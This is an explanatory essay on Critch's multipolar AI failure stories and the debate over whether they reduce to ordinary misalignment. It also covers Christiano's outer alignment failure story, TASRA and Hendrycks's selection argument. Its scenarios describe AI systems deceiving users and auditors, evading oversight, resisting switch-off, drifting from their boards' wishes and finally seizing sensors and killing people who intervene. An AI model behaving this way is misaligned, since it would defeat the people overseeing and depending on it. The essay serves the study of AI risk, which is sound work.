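Critch wrote versions 1b and 1c by editing 1a, marking the changes in the text and keeping the ending. The three versions illustrate what it would mean for the process to be robust, but they can't be evidence that it is, because Critch chose how each one ends.

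Version 1d also illustrates the concept less well than the others. News sites that shape public opinion and drones that visit heads of state look like the work of particular organizations with plans, and much of the story would fit a conventional AI takeover. Critch does argue that self-copying factories are more likely with many powers than with one, because competition favors whoever produces fastest. But he doesn't explain why the three factory-building DAOs can avoid conflict by agreeing to divide up the Earth and the space above it, when the human governments in 1c can't agree to keep their reporting rules.

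### Flash wars

The other two stories are about war. Countries A and B each develop AI that monitors foreign arsenals, hoping to deter an attack. In the version without humans in the loop, each country sets its system to respond to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies. Country A's system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In the version with humans in the loop, teams of people monitor the system's output and have public instructions to retaliate in the same way. Country A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, and the resulting war again kills everyone.

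Critch identifies the RAAP in both stories as the practice of deterring major threats with major threats. Adding people makes little difference if they are ordered to do exactly what the machine would have done. Critch doesn't object to also calling these wars accidents. More reliable detectors would make them less likely. So would more trust between the countries or some way to de-escalate, which would reduce what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk.

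The second story depends heavily on people following orders, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each of the two countries' systems has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm every year, the chances are independent, and every false alarm leads to war. Over fifty years, the chance of war is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If people check the alarms and catch nine in ten of the false ones, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent. In a well-known case from September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of incoming American missiles, judged it to be false and reported a malfunction. He was part of a system of mutual deterrence much like the one in the story, and who was on duty may have mattered a great deal.

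Critch also imagined a slow world war in which both sides reluctantly build ever more lethal robots until no people are left, though a slow war would give peacemakers more chances to intervene. Critch still thought it would be good for some AI researchers to start with the fast stories, because machines make most of the decisions in them, which makes it easier to specify what happens in technical terms. Researchers could then ask what changes if people carry out some steps more slowly.

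### Two explanations and their remedies

An agent-focused explanation of the slow Production Web stories is that many agents destroy humanity together, each playing a significant part and none being the main cause. An agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce leads to processes that gradually exclude humans, first from control and then from existence. Critch compares the two explanations to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. Both can be true, but they suggest different actions.

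The solution based on the agent-focused explanation is to give every agent a strong enough preference against the marginalization and extinction of humans. The solution based on the agent-agnostic explanation is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce ways of interacting that are demonstrably more cooperative. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, but says more work is needed to clarify what level of pressure is tolerable in a given industry and what would convince the people in it that a new arrangement is more cooperative. Until someone does that work, it is hard to know what a government should do to follow the advice.

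*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar division in its practical guidance for companies. It traces how the conditions under which companies deploy AI agents lead to failures, and it identifies whether the deploying organization can apply each possible control alone or must coordinate with others. For instance, a company in the Production Web could test its own management software, but it couldn't make its whole industry negotiate more slowly.

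Gilbert (tkgilbert) wrote that the most likely path to multipolar failure is particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI companies. This is slightly at odds with Critch's advice. Antitrust authorities break up monopolies and punish agreements between rivals, which tends to increase competition, and competition drives the Production Web. The new grounds would also have to cover harms other than high prices, because prices in the story are very low.

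Critch also worried that the researchers who thought in technical terms about existential risk hardly overlapped with those who thought in technical terms about agent-agnostic processes, for example by studying how alliances form among AI systems trained together. Critch thought that even learning what humans value was partly a task for society as a whole, a view that came out of conversations with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If that is right, a society can fail to learn what its members value even if it has many AI systems that are good at learning what one person wants.

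### Processes that protect people

Critch counts some RAAPs as good and gives regulatory markets as an example. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments set the outcomes regulation must achieve and let private regulators compete to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and governments would oversee the regulators. They hoped a market would attract money and talent that governments can't. In 2017, Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the total budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion.

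Such a market could protect people even if some of its regulators were bad, as long as the government replaced them. It could also fail, because a company that chooses its own regulator may prefer a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield discuss the risks of capture and collusion. They cite the credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as examples of the limits of mixing public and private oversight. They are more hopeful about private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of legal services in the United Kingdom.

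*Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets, assumes that a single government sets the regulators' incentives and has enough power to make AI companies work with at least one regulator. Governments lack this power in version 1c of the Production Web, where companies can move to countries with looser rules. Clark and Hadfield wanted these markets to be global, partly because nations are under pressure to weaken or forgo regulation to stay competitive.

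Related ideas have begun to enter American state law. California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reported that it sets out how independent organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. A California Assembly analysis described these organizations as effectively "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system exceeds the minimum requirements. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot program, which Hadfield praised in a press release from Fathom, the group that sponsored the California bill. These are state laws, so they leave open what happens if other places compete by setting weaker requirements.

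Critch's other example of a good process is the high-reliability organization. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on studies of how nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid avoid accidents. The organizations that run them study near misses and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They employ people with varied expertise so that somebody will question the obvious interpretation of an event. A small group always watches the whole operation, and teams practice improvising. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, which is a useful kind of agent-agnosticism because it doesn't matter who notices the problem.

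Dietterich wanted AI systems to be part of this, watching the human team for overconfidence and complacency and halting operations themselves if necessary. He also argued against using AI where the people around it have no chance of being reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and got 2,451 false alarms while catching 234 people with outstanding warrants. Officers with time to check each match may cope with that many false alarms, but an officer using face recognition in a body camera during a gunfight can't.

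An aircraft carrier can suspend flights to investigate a near miss without losing business to a competitor. The companies in Critch's stories may well lose customers if they stop production for the same reason, so they will find it hard to stay highly reliable unless their competitors have to follow the same rules.

### Testing whether a process is robust

To test whether a process is robust, one has to know what outcome it tends toward, which changes it should survive and how long it should take to recover. The stories are clear about the outcome but much vaguer about the timing. Critch writes that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the companies, as long as they eventually do. If "eventually" has no time limit, a century of successful regulation wouldn't count against the claim.

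If the claim includes a time limit, several findings would count against it. One would be an agent that nobody can replace. If one of the people walking to the restaurant has booked the table and is paying for everyone, dinner is probably off without that person, although the group could manage without any one of the others. Similarly, if every automated company depended on a single chipmaker, that chipmaker could halt the process by refusing to sell. Another finding would be companies that kept human managers for decades without losing customers, which would mean that the control loop was weak or absent.

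Competition may lead to different results in different industries. Critch gives the race to the bottom on safety as an example of a RAAP, but also cites 2020 policy research by Hunt, which emphasized that there have been races to the top and to the middle. If so, predicting the result of competition requires knowing what companies' customers and regulators reward.

Competitive pressure to automate could also be much harder to resist in an industry with many companies than in one with only a few. Suppose a single company can force all the others to automate by doing so first, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back. With three companies, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. With a hundred companies, it is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

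Critch claims that the process survives changes in the agents, so a treaty or law that stopped it would not refute the claim. It would bind all hundred companies at once, so their decisions would no longer be independent. That is a change to the mechanism, which is where Critch thinks people should intervene. But the concept is useful only if people can tell beforehand whether a change affects the agents or the mechanism. Replacing the head of a company is clearly a change of agent, but electing a government that then rewrites competition law is harder to classify.

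### The assumption of efficiency

In a review reprinted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi called the post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios. Shimi had made everyone they mentored on alignment study it, because it shows that a catastrophe doesn't require an agent to take over the world. Shimi also found some of its assumptions unconvincing, and another reader asked which ones.

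Shimi answered that almost all the scenarios assume a significant part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. In them, companies replace workers as soon as software can do the job, and automated systems replace banks as soon as the banks are too slow. In reality, large companies can get away with being inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates too much. Shimi expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

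Critch's stories require only that enough companies automate to supply one another. A supermarket whose customers insist on human cashiers could stay outside the production web without affecting it much. But the web needs land, raw materials, construction and electricity, and efficiency alone often isn't enough to succeed in those industries. Many electricity suppliers are regulated monopolies, landowners can refuse to sell, and a permit for a new mine can take years. These obstacles matter less in version 1a, which allows years for each stage, than in version 1d, where work on mines and factories begins within six months of the software's release.

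Whether they would only delay the outcome depends on how people use the time. In twenty years, governments might agree on common rules, or automated companies might buy the utilities. Another reader disagreed with Shimi on a more basic point. This reader accepted that some important problems have nothing to do with agency, but thought that the biggest ones do concern agency and that the post distracted from them.

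## The reply that the scenarios describe ordinary misalignment

Critch's stories started a long argument in the comments. Kosoy wrote that the management assistants and DAOs in the stories don't pursue the goals of the people who own or use them. If so, the Production Web is an example of the problem alignment researchers were already trying to solve, but with more systems involved. Christiano made the same objection at greater length, and the researcher Carl Shulman supported it.

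### Why would the shareholders starve?

In the Production Web scenario, people die because farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and some of the dead are the companies' owners. The machines still get new factories and plenty of electricity. Christiano asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would work harder to secure electricity than to keep them alive.

Competition alone doesn't answer this reply. A company with loyal AI would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce about as much as it could. Competition explains why the company produces and invests so much, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. People today also produce a great deal, mostly as a means to other things they want. If a company produces for the sake of production, either someone gave control to a system that values production for itself, which is a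 failure of single/single alignment, or a new collective agent has formed with aims that none of its parts share. Critch hadn't described such an agent.

Christiano then asked what a loyal automated chief executive would decide as its company stopped benefiting people. It might hand over to a disloyal successor, but that would again be ordinary misalignment. If rivals would overtake it for spending much on people, it could go on accumulating resources in much the same way and let the shareholders decide how to use them. Christiano thought that keeping people safe and comfortable in the meantime would cost very little, a claim that depends on an argument about savings rates. It could also tell the board what was happening, since a system that exists to serve people has as much reason as they do to avoid their extinction.

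Shulman thought it would be very hard to make the stories come true without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments. On this view, competition is dangerous mainly because it leads people to give badly aligned AI too much freedom. If AI systems honestly tried to help their users, most of the risk would disappear, partly because governments would hear about the danger in time to act.

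Kosoy accepted that a world with many AI systems raises its own technical problems. Systems loyal to different users might interact in a way that leaves all the users worse off. Loyal AI might also have to compete with disloyal AI already in use, so safety measures must not make it less capable. Kosoy suspected that no method could fully meet this requirement and that loyal systems would therefore need a significant head start. But Kosoy couldn't find either problem in the stories, and Critch replied that the stories were about exactly the first problem.

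The critics' argument is strongest when the disaster kills the owners too. In the two-company game, both companies drop human review and get 1 each, which is tolerable. Suppose instead that everyone dies if both drop review, so each company gets −100. If B drops review, A now gets 0 by keeping it and −100 by dropping it, so a loyal adviser would tell A to keep it. Dropping review is no longer the better choice in every case, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

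The dilemma returns when there are many companies. Suppose there are a hundred, and the disaster happens once fifty have dropped review. If eighty already have, a company that keeps review loses business and saves nobody. Its loyal AI would have no reason to recommend that the company hold back alone, but it would have strong reason to recommend a rule that binds all of them. The disaster is therefore still possible with loyal AI, but only if a hundred companies with very capable advisers fail to agree on a deal that would save their owners' lives, and Critch's stories don't explain why they would fail.

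One commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. Companies mostly try to raise the value of their shares, and that can hurt the people who hold them. A company might poison the town where its shareholders live. An investor who owns shares in two rivals loses money if one destroys the other. An AI system that faithfully maximized the share price could therefore do what the company asked and still harm its owners. This reply is good but limited. It doesn't require any AI system to disobey, but shareholders running out of oxygen would presumably want to change the instructions, and Christiano would still ask why a loyal system didn't let them.

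Christiano's argument also applies only to shareholders. Many people own no shares, and a company perfectly loyal to its shareholders might do nothing to feed anyone else. That would resemble Kosoy's outcome B, in which AI serves a small part of the population. That future could be terrible, but some people would survive, whereas Critch's stories all end in extinction.

### The automated chief executive

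Critch asked the critics to point to a decision in the stories that showed an AI system failing its user. When Christiano pressed the case of the automated chief executive, Critch described it in more detail. At first, the chief executive meets regularly with the board, whose members correct it so that it serves them better. These meetings slow the company down, so as rivals get faster, the board increasingly tells the chief executive to act without meeting first. It may warn the board members that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards never reach an agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

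Critch regarded this chief executive as highly, though not perfectly, aligned because it is following the board's instruction to go faster. He thought the companies would bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as producing more, but fail to agree on complex ones, such as protecting human values. Each board would accept a small loss of alignment in its own company while wishing the other boards wouldn't.

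Christiano thought the chief executive was clearly misaligned because it keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants. He expected exactly this behavior if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies used existing machine learning anyway. He also considered a system misaligned if it understands that its actions will lead to its owners' deaths and behaves well only when somebody can check. He saw both as central cases of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. He agreed with Critch, however, that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

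On the usual definition of intent alignment, Christiano seems to be right if the chief executive understands where things are heading. The board wants speed, but it wants to stay alive much more, and a system trying to do what the board wants would take both into account. If the system doesn't understand, it could be aligned but mistaken. Its warning therefore matters a great deal. A board might dismiss a warning that decisions will be a little less accurate. It would be much stranger for a board to be told that the present course will kill everyone in the room and answer that done is better than perfect, which is roughly the board's reply in Critch's version.

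The story also depends on how much the meetings slow the company down. A board that insists on approving every deal will hold up a company that makes a thousand deals a day. But if the company stopped work for two days every three months to explain itself, it would lose only about 2 percent of its time. It might not have to stop at all, because other copies of the software could keep trading. Critch's version is more plausible if the business has become so complicated that a useful meeting takes months of preparation.

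Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives don't solve the problem themselves. Each could explain to its board what will happen if the world keeps accelerating, propose a way to coordinate, and approach other companies whose systems have reached the same conclusion. If AI systems that serve their own users well can develop bargaining methods, people may not need to develop them in advance. Critch replied that loyalty to one board doesn't make a system successful at bargaining with other companies.

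### Alignment as a matter of degree

Part of the disagreement came from two uses of the word "aligned". Christiano used it as a yes-or-no term, as he did in the AXRP interview later that year. Critch preferred to ask how aligned a system is, because he expected researchers to find ways to improve alignment but not to guarantee that it was perfect. He considered it very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as exactly 1. For example, 1 to the power of a million is still 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero.

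In this calculation, as in the one in Critch's 2020 post, 0.9999 is the chance that each independent decision avoids disaster, and mistakes cannot be corrected. If 0.9999 is instead the share of its potential value that each decision achieves, a million separate decisions together lose only 0.01 percent of their potential value.

The figure makes more sense if errors build on each other. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99 percent of a system's remaining alignment with its board, and each meeting restores it completely. With a meeting after every thousand decisions, alignment never falls below about 90 percent. If the board waits for ten thousand decisions, alignment falls to about 37 percent. This fits the story of the chief executive fairly well, because the board gradually gives up the meetings that stop errors from accumulating.

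But a system that was trying to do what the board wanted might notice the drift and ask for a meeting. Critch considered whether systems close enough to perfect alignment would become fully aligned on their own. He doubted that many systems would be close enough, and that anyone could say what counted as close enough without knowing how other people and companies were bargaining.

A commenter offered an example of how two fairly well-aligned systems might do great harm together. Each system gives 90 percent of its weight to human values and 10 percent to control of resources. Each has learned the best response to the other's strategy, and the only stable result is a ruthless competition for resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The same commenter objected that systems this bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources. The commenter added that an AI system that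 planned by predicting its users' approval wouldn't choose this strategy, because they wouldn't approve of it.

The example is easier to believe with many systems than with two. With these weights, a system takes more resources whenever its gain in control is more than nine times the loss to human values, if both are measured on the same scale. One system among a thousand may correctly judge that its own extra factory does hardly any harm, but a thousand such factories may do enormous harm. Systems that gave all their weight to human values would have no such reason to build the factories, so even here the 10 percent not given to human values makes a difference.

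Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he placed the systems in the Production Web very low on the scale because they know they could do much better for their owners and don't care. He also found the stories hard to reconcile with Critch's view that companies would solve single/single alignment because customers would pay for it. If the incentives were that strong, the companies wouldn't sell systems that end up leaving their own shareholders with nothing.

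Critch answered that companies want AI to be reliable enough to use, not as reliable as possible. He expected companies to release a system once it could maintain or increase its users' competitive advantage, but an economy in which humans survive might require a much higher standard. Christiano didn't expect the two of them to agree about how alignment affects the timing of a release, so they stopped discussing it. The unresolved question is important because a society could do a lot of work on alignment and still put systems into use before that work was good enough.

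### A story in which every machine is misaligned

Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) about two weeks after Critch's post. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post, which he found similar in many ways, reminded him to publish it. "Outer" alignment concerns the goal that developers train a system on, while "inner" alignment concerns whether the system adopts that goal. In Christiano's story the systems do adopt the goal, but it is slightly wrong, because developers train them to produce results that people will judge to be good.

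At first everything makes sense. AI runs factories, warehouses and shipping, invests money and designs weapons. Everybody is making money, and the United States is anxious to grow as fast as China. Before long, people can no longer assess factory designs or investments, so they judge them by results: their account balances rise, customers like the products, and American cities survive the war games.

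Some early failures are easy to understand. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city report that all is well. Developers respond by penalizing any fraud that comes to light later and by adding cameras, satellites and auditors who check other auditors. These repairs stop systems from doing things that people will eventually find out about. But they also train the systems to make sure that nothing looks wrong, which doesn't guarantee that nothing is.

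Eventually the checks become too complicated for people to follow. AI watchdogs are little help because some always report that everything is fine and others always report a danger they can't explain. At one stage people could still shut the machines down, but neither the United States nor China will do it alone. Meanwhile, life gets better by every measure people have. In the end, machines seize the cameras and data centers, replace the training data with permanently good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

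Critch asked whether the individual machines were misaligned or only the system as a whole. Christiano answered that every machine was, and gave examples. The financial adviser knows that its client will be angry in a few months. An honest watchdog would explain to people how the sensors might fail and which policies could prevent it. The machines that build the sensors deliberately leave weaknesses in them, although nobody wants that. No machine in the story tries to help people but fails because of the others.

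| | Production Web | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* |
|---|---|---|
| What the machines pursue | Production in their own industry | Results that people will judge to be good |
| Response to early problems | Regulators fall behind or countries loosen the rules | People repair each fault and add more checks |
| Role of competition | Companies and countries give up control to keep up | Neither superpower will shut the machines down alone |
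| How people lose | Land, water and oxygen run out | Machines take over the sensors and stop anyone who interferes |
| Author's explanation | Competitive pressure and failed bargaining between imperfectly aligned companies | Every machine is misaligned |

Christiano's version answers his own question about the shareholders more clearly than the Production Web does. The shareholders receive real money and useful products for years because the machines depend on their reports of satisfaction. Once the machines control those reports, the shareholders' actual condition no longer matters to the machines. In the Production Web, people can see that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, and it is less clear why the companies' AI ignores these people.

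Christiano didn't consider his version especially likely. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected, each at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations. He thought real societies might well fall into disorder much earlier, with AI committing fraud everywhere. In the story, the world goes from "kind of weird" to explosive change in about three years. Christiano thought people would have much more time to solve the problem if that took thirty.

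*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares these stories with several others and classifies the Production Web as a more serious failure of outer alignment than Christiano's scenario. Christiano's machines try to produce a world that people would approve of, whereas Critch's companies train their systems to maximize production without regard to approval. This classification supports the critics' reading, but it relies on how Critch describes the companies' objectives, and he said he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned".

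The two authors otherwise saw the danger quite similarly. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely risk was a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields. This fairly describes the Production Web before people start to die. One can therefore accept Christiano's diagnosis without imagining a single machine plotting to take over the world.

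### What would have to go wrong

Shah summarized both stories for the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2021. He thought each story needed both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, and would be implausible if either were removed or made much less severe. Critch agreed. So Critch accepted much of the critics' argument, at least for the Production Web, and the critics would presumably accept that a world able to coordinate could refuse to use misaligned AI.

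This doesn't show which failure is more important. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that companies use badly aligned AI and, if they do, a 40 percent chance that people fail to coordinate in time. The chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, and halving either number reduces it to 10 percent. In practice, the two failures also affect each other. Competition can make a company release AI before it is well aligned, and AI that lies to its users makes it harder for them to agree.

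Sammy Martin thought the dispute might depend on how hard it is to bring the system back into line, which is the work that the chief executive's meetings with the board represent. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano is right to treat the scenario as a central case of misalignment. Martin guessed that Christiano expected this work to get much harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected it to stay fairly easy but still cost too much in a competitive market.

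On Martin's reading, Critch's approach makes most sense if people can live safely with imperfect AI for a long time by watching it constantly. The AI would pursue a goal such as profit or approval without deception, and institutions could keep it in check if competition didn't undermine their oversight. In Christiano's story, people try this, and it works until they can no longer understand the systems that do the watching. The story illustrates how oversight could fail, but it isn't strong evidence that it will, because Christiano chose unusually difficult conditions for alignment. Reducing competition might save people if they can keep their oversight effective, but otherwise it might only give them more time to find a better method of alignment.

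The reader who called Critch's post a distraction considered this opinion similar to Kosoy's and Christiano's, but it goes a little further than their argument requires. Someone can believe that the machines in the Production Web are misaligned and still want to know why so many companies would use them. In Christiano's own story, nobody stops the machines partly because of the rivalry between the United States and China.

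### How much of the dispute is about words

A comment under Critch's post described the difference between the Production Web and Christiano's story as merely semantic. That is mostly true of the events in the two stories. Critch was happy to use "misaligned" for what he would have called "imperfectly aligned", and Christiano was happy to talk about degrees of alignment. Both imagined companies adopting AI that serves people well enough for now, while humans understand less and less of what it does. Christiano thought customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that pleased the board and passed their audits, so commercial pressure might not make AI safe enough. This is close to Critch's point that companies release AI that meets too low a standard.

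The same AI catastrophe can fit the categories of misalignment, misuse and accident. The researcher Katja Grace imagined a businessman called Bob, whose AI eventually devotes all the resources in the universe to thriving 21st-century businesses. This sounds like misalignment, because the result satisfies the AI's strange values. But it also sounds like misuse, because Bob knows what will happen and prefers it to a long human future in which his own business does less well. For the lawmakers who left the decision to Bob, it may be an accident.

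A real disagreement remains about what would happen if boards could buy AI that was truly loyal and just as fast as the alternatives. Christiano expected this to prevent the Production Web. Critch could accept that for perfectly loyal AI and still doubt that it would be available in time, or that slightly imperfect systems would stay safe once every company depended on them. How well AI has to serve its owners before they can safely stop checking it is partly a technical question, so defining terms or inventing scenarios will not answer it.

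Christiano claimed only that intent alignment was enough to avoid the problem in the Production Web. He thought AI could cause or worsen many other existential risks that intent alignment wouldn't solve. The critics therefore considerably weakened Critch's main example, but they didn't show that every multipolar failure requires misalignment. A better example would follow particular AI systems through particular decisions, showing how each one served its principal and how the combined result was still fatal. Critch ended his exchange with Christiano by planning a new post that would turn the thread's main confusions into clearer concepts.

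## How the structural view developed from 2021 to 2024

After Christiano's objection, Critch needed a better account of how AI could destroy humanity even if each system served its owner. Over the next three years, he and several other researchers described ways this might happen. Some depend on competition, others on malicious people, and one on people who don't mind if humanity dies out.

### What researchers expected in 2020

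Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported what specialists thought before Critch published the Production Web. In August 2020 they asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

- A single hostile AI quickly takes over the world.
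- Many AI systems, which training has accidentally taught to seek influence, fail catastrophically (the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*).
- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future (the first part).
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

Seventy-five researchers answered. The median probability for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. Respondents disagreed a lot. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, yet 64 percent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 percent or less. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

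None of the survey's options described loyal AI systems that ruin everyone through competition. The 20 percent for "other scenarios" is not good evidence for that idea, since at least a few respondents used it for variations on the listed scenarios. The three scenarios with misaligned AI had a combined median of 50 percent. The survey also defined AI catastrophe so broadly that a nuclear war counts if better AI would have prevented it. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to count such cases, and the researchers advised readers to treat the results with caution.

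### Harm with no responsible party

Two years later, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted the ways AI could harm society as a whole by who is accountable. Russell had earlier treated humanity and its machines as if they were one human and one machine, but he and Critch now argued that this picture is not enough. Their taxonomy is a series of questions, in which each "yes" leads to the next.

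| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: willful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |

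If the answer to the last question is yes, the harm is Type 6, weaponization by a state. The taxonomy covers every case, but Critch and Russell admit that this isn't much of an achievement, because sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case too. They hoped that a taxonomy based on accountability would show where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

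Type 1 covers multipolar failure. In one of its stories, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether job applicants will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to meet their basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests make its predictions look right, which makes it even harder for these people to get jobs. Courts try to ban the algorithm but struggle because it relies on information that anyone can find or buy.

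This is a much smaller disaster than extinction, but it is much easier to believe than the Production Web, and replacing any one employer would hardly change it. The categories can also blur. One could call this Type 2, because a particular group of scientists wrote the algorithm and their invention had a bigger effect than they expected.

Critch and Russell also retell the Production Web. In their version, the automated companies learn their objectives by imitating human business leaders, and pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The ending is less certain than in 2021. In the best case, people shut the companies down and face decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies or die before they can organize.

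To prevent this, the authors want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and some institution to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide and whether people could still shut them down. They warn that if only a few places adopt rules, harmful algorithms may just run elsewhere.

The taxonomy doesn't settle the argument with Christiano, because it sorts harms by who is accountable, not by whether the AI was aligned. Someone could classify the Production Web as Type 1 and still think that every AI system in it is misaligned. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that TASRA also doesn't distinguish catastrophes by how many humans help to cause them.

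### Selection among AI systems

Critch had said that competitive pressure pushes humans out but had less to say about what it does to the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, offered an answer from biology. Evolution by natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
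- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI seems to meet all three conditions. Companies and armies will want different systems for different jobs, developers build new systems from old ones, and customers copy or buy some much more than others. Hendrycks then argues that the systems that spread fastest will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of people, even if they don't intend to. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will generally do better. Systems that are hard to switch off will also outlast those that are easy to switch off.

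AI agents that cut legal corners can become the majority with only a small growth advantage. If they start as 1 percent of all agents and their number relative to the rest grows 10 percent each generation, they will be in the majority after 49 generations, because 1.1^49 is about 107, enough to overcome being outnumbered 99 to 1. Forty-nine human generations take about a thousand years, but AI developers might get through 49 versions very quickly.

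Hendrycks doubts that the reasons animals and people cooperate would protect us from AI systems. People return favors because they expect more in the future, and humans may have nothing to offer much more capable AI systems. Animals make sacrifices for their relatives, but AI systems are far more closely related to each other than to us. Group loyalty could make matters worse if AI systems see themselves as the group. Moral reasoning would help only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, if those truths are good for humans, and if AI systems choose to act on them.

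One objection is that people choose which AI systems to keep, as breeders choose dogs. If auditors in the example removed 10 percent of the corner-cutting agents in each generation, the agents' relative growth would be 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and their share would slowly shrink. Hendrycks replies that companies under pressure will choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices are part of natural selection. A clever system may also behave well during an audit and badly afterward, and it may be too late to remove a system once everyone depends on it.

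This reply is fair, but it makes the conclusion depend on what buyers and regulators reward, which the three conditions don't determine. In Hendrycks's own example of web browsers, Internet Explorer lost its users partly because it was slow, unstable and insecure, so selection favored a safer product. The argument is stronger for AI agents that can deceive people to save themselves, which browsers can't do. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection matters, and that it would be weak if AI systems adapted slowly, varied little and faced little competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and describes the likely result as an ecosystem of competing AIs that people may be unable to control.

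### When the principal's wishes conflict

Hendrycks and Critch assumed that it is clear what a loyal AI system would do. Kulveit and Hadshar questioned this in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023). An aligned system should do what its principal wants, but the principal may have parts that want different things. For example, a person may want both to go to sleep and to watch another video.

"What H wants" could then mean what each part wants, or the result of H's usual way of settling such conflicts. It could also mean the result of a better procedure, one that leaves no way to satisfy one part more without satisfying another less. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest asking whether H is aligned with itself. On most existing definitions of alignment, the answer is unclear or clearly no.

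A powerful assistant has to resolve the conflict somehow. If it always serves the part of H that is giving the orders, it may strengthen that part against the rest. Kulveit, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, worried that if a powerful process kept refining conflicting values, they could develop in almost any direction, including some very bad ones.

The board in Critch's story also has conflicting wishes, but its wish to survive is clearly stronger. Self-unalignment is therefore a poor explanation of Critch's extinction stories, but it better explains how people could slowly give up things they value while their assistants did as they asked.

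### Many smaller harms

A catastrophe might also build up from harms that are already familiar. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that discussions of existential risk should cover AI much less powerful than a superintelligence, including systems already in use. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed a fuller account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligence causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

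The main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't coordinate because nobody trusts anybody, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

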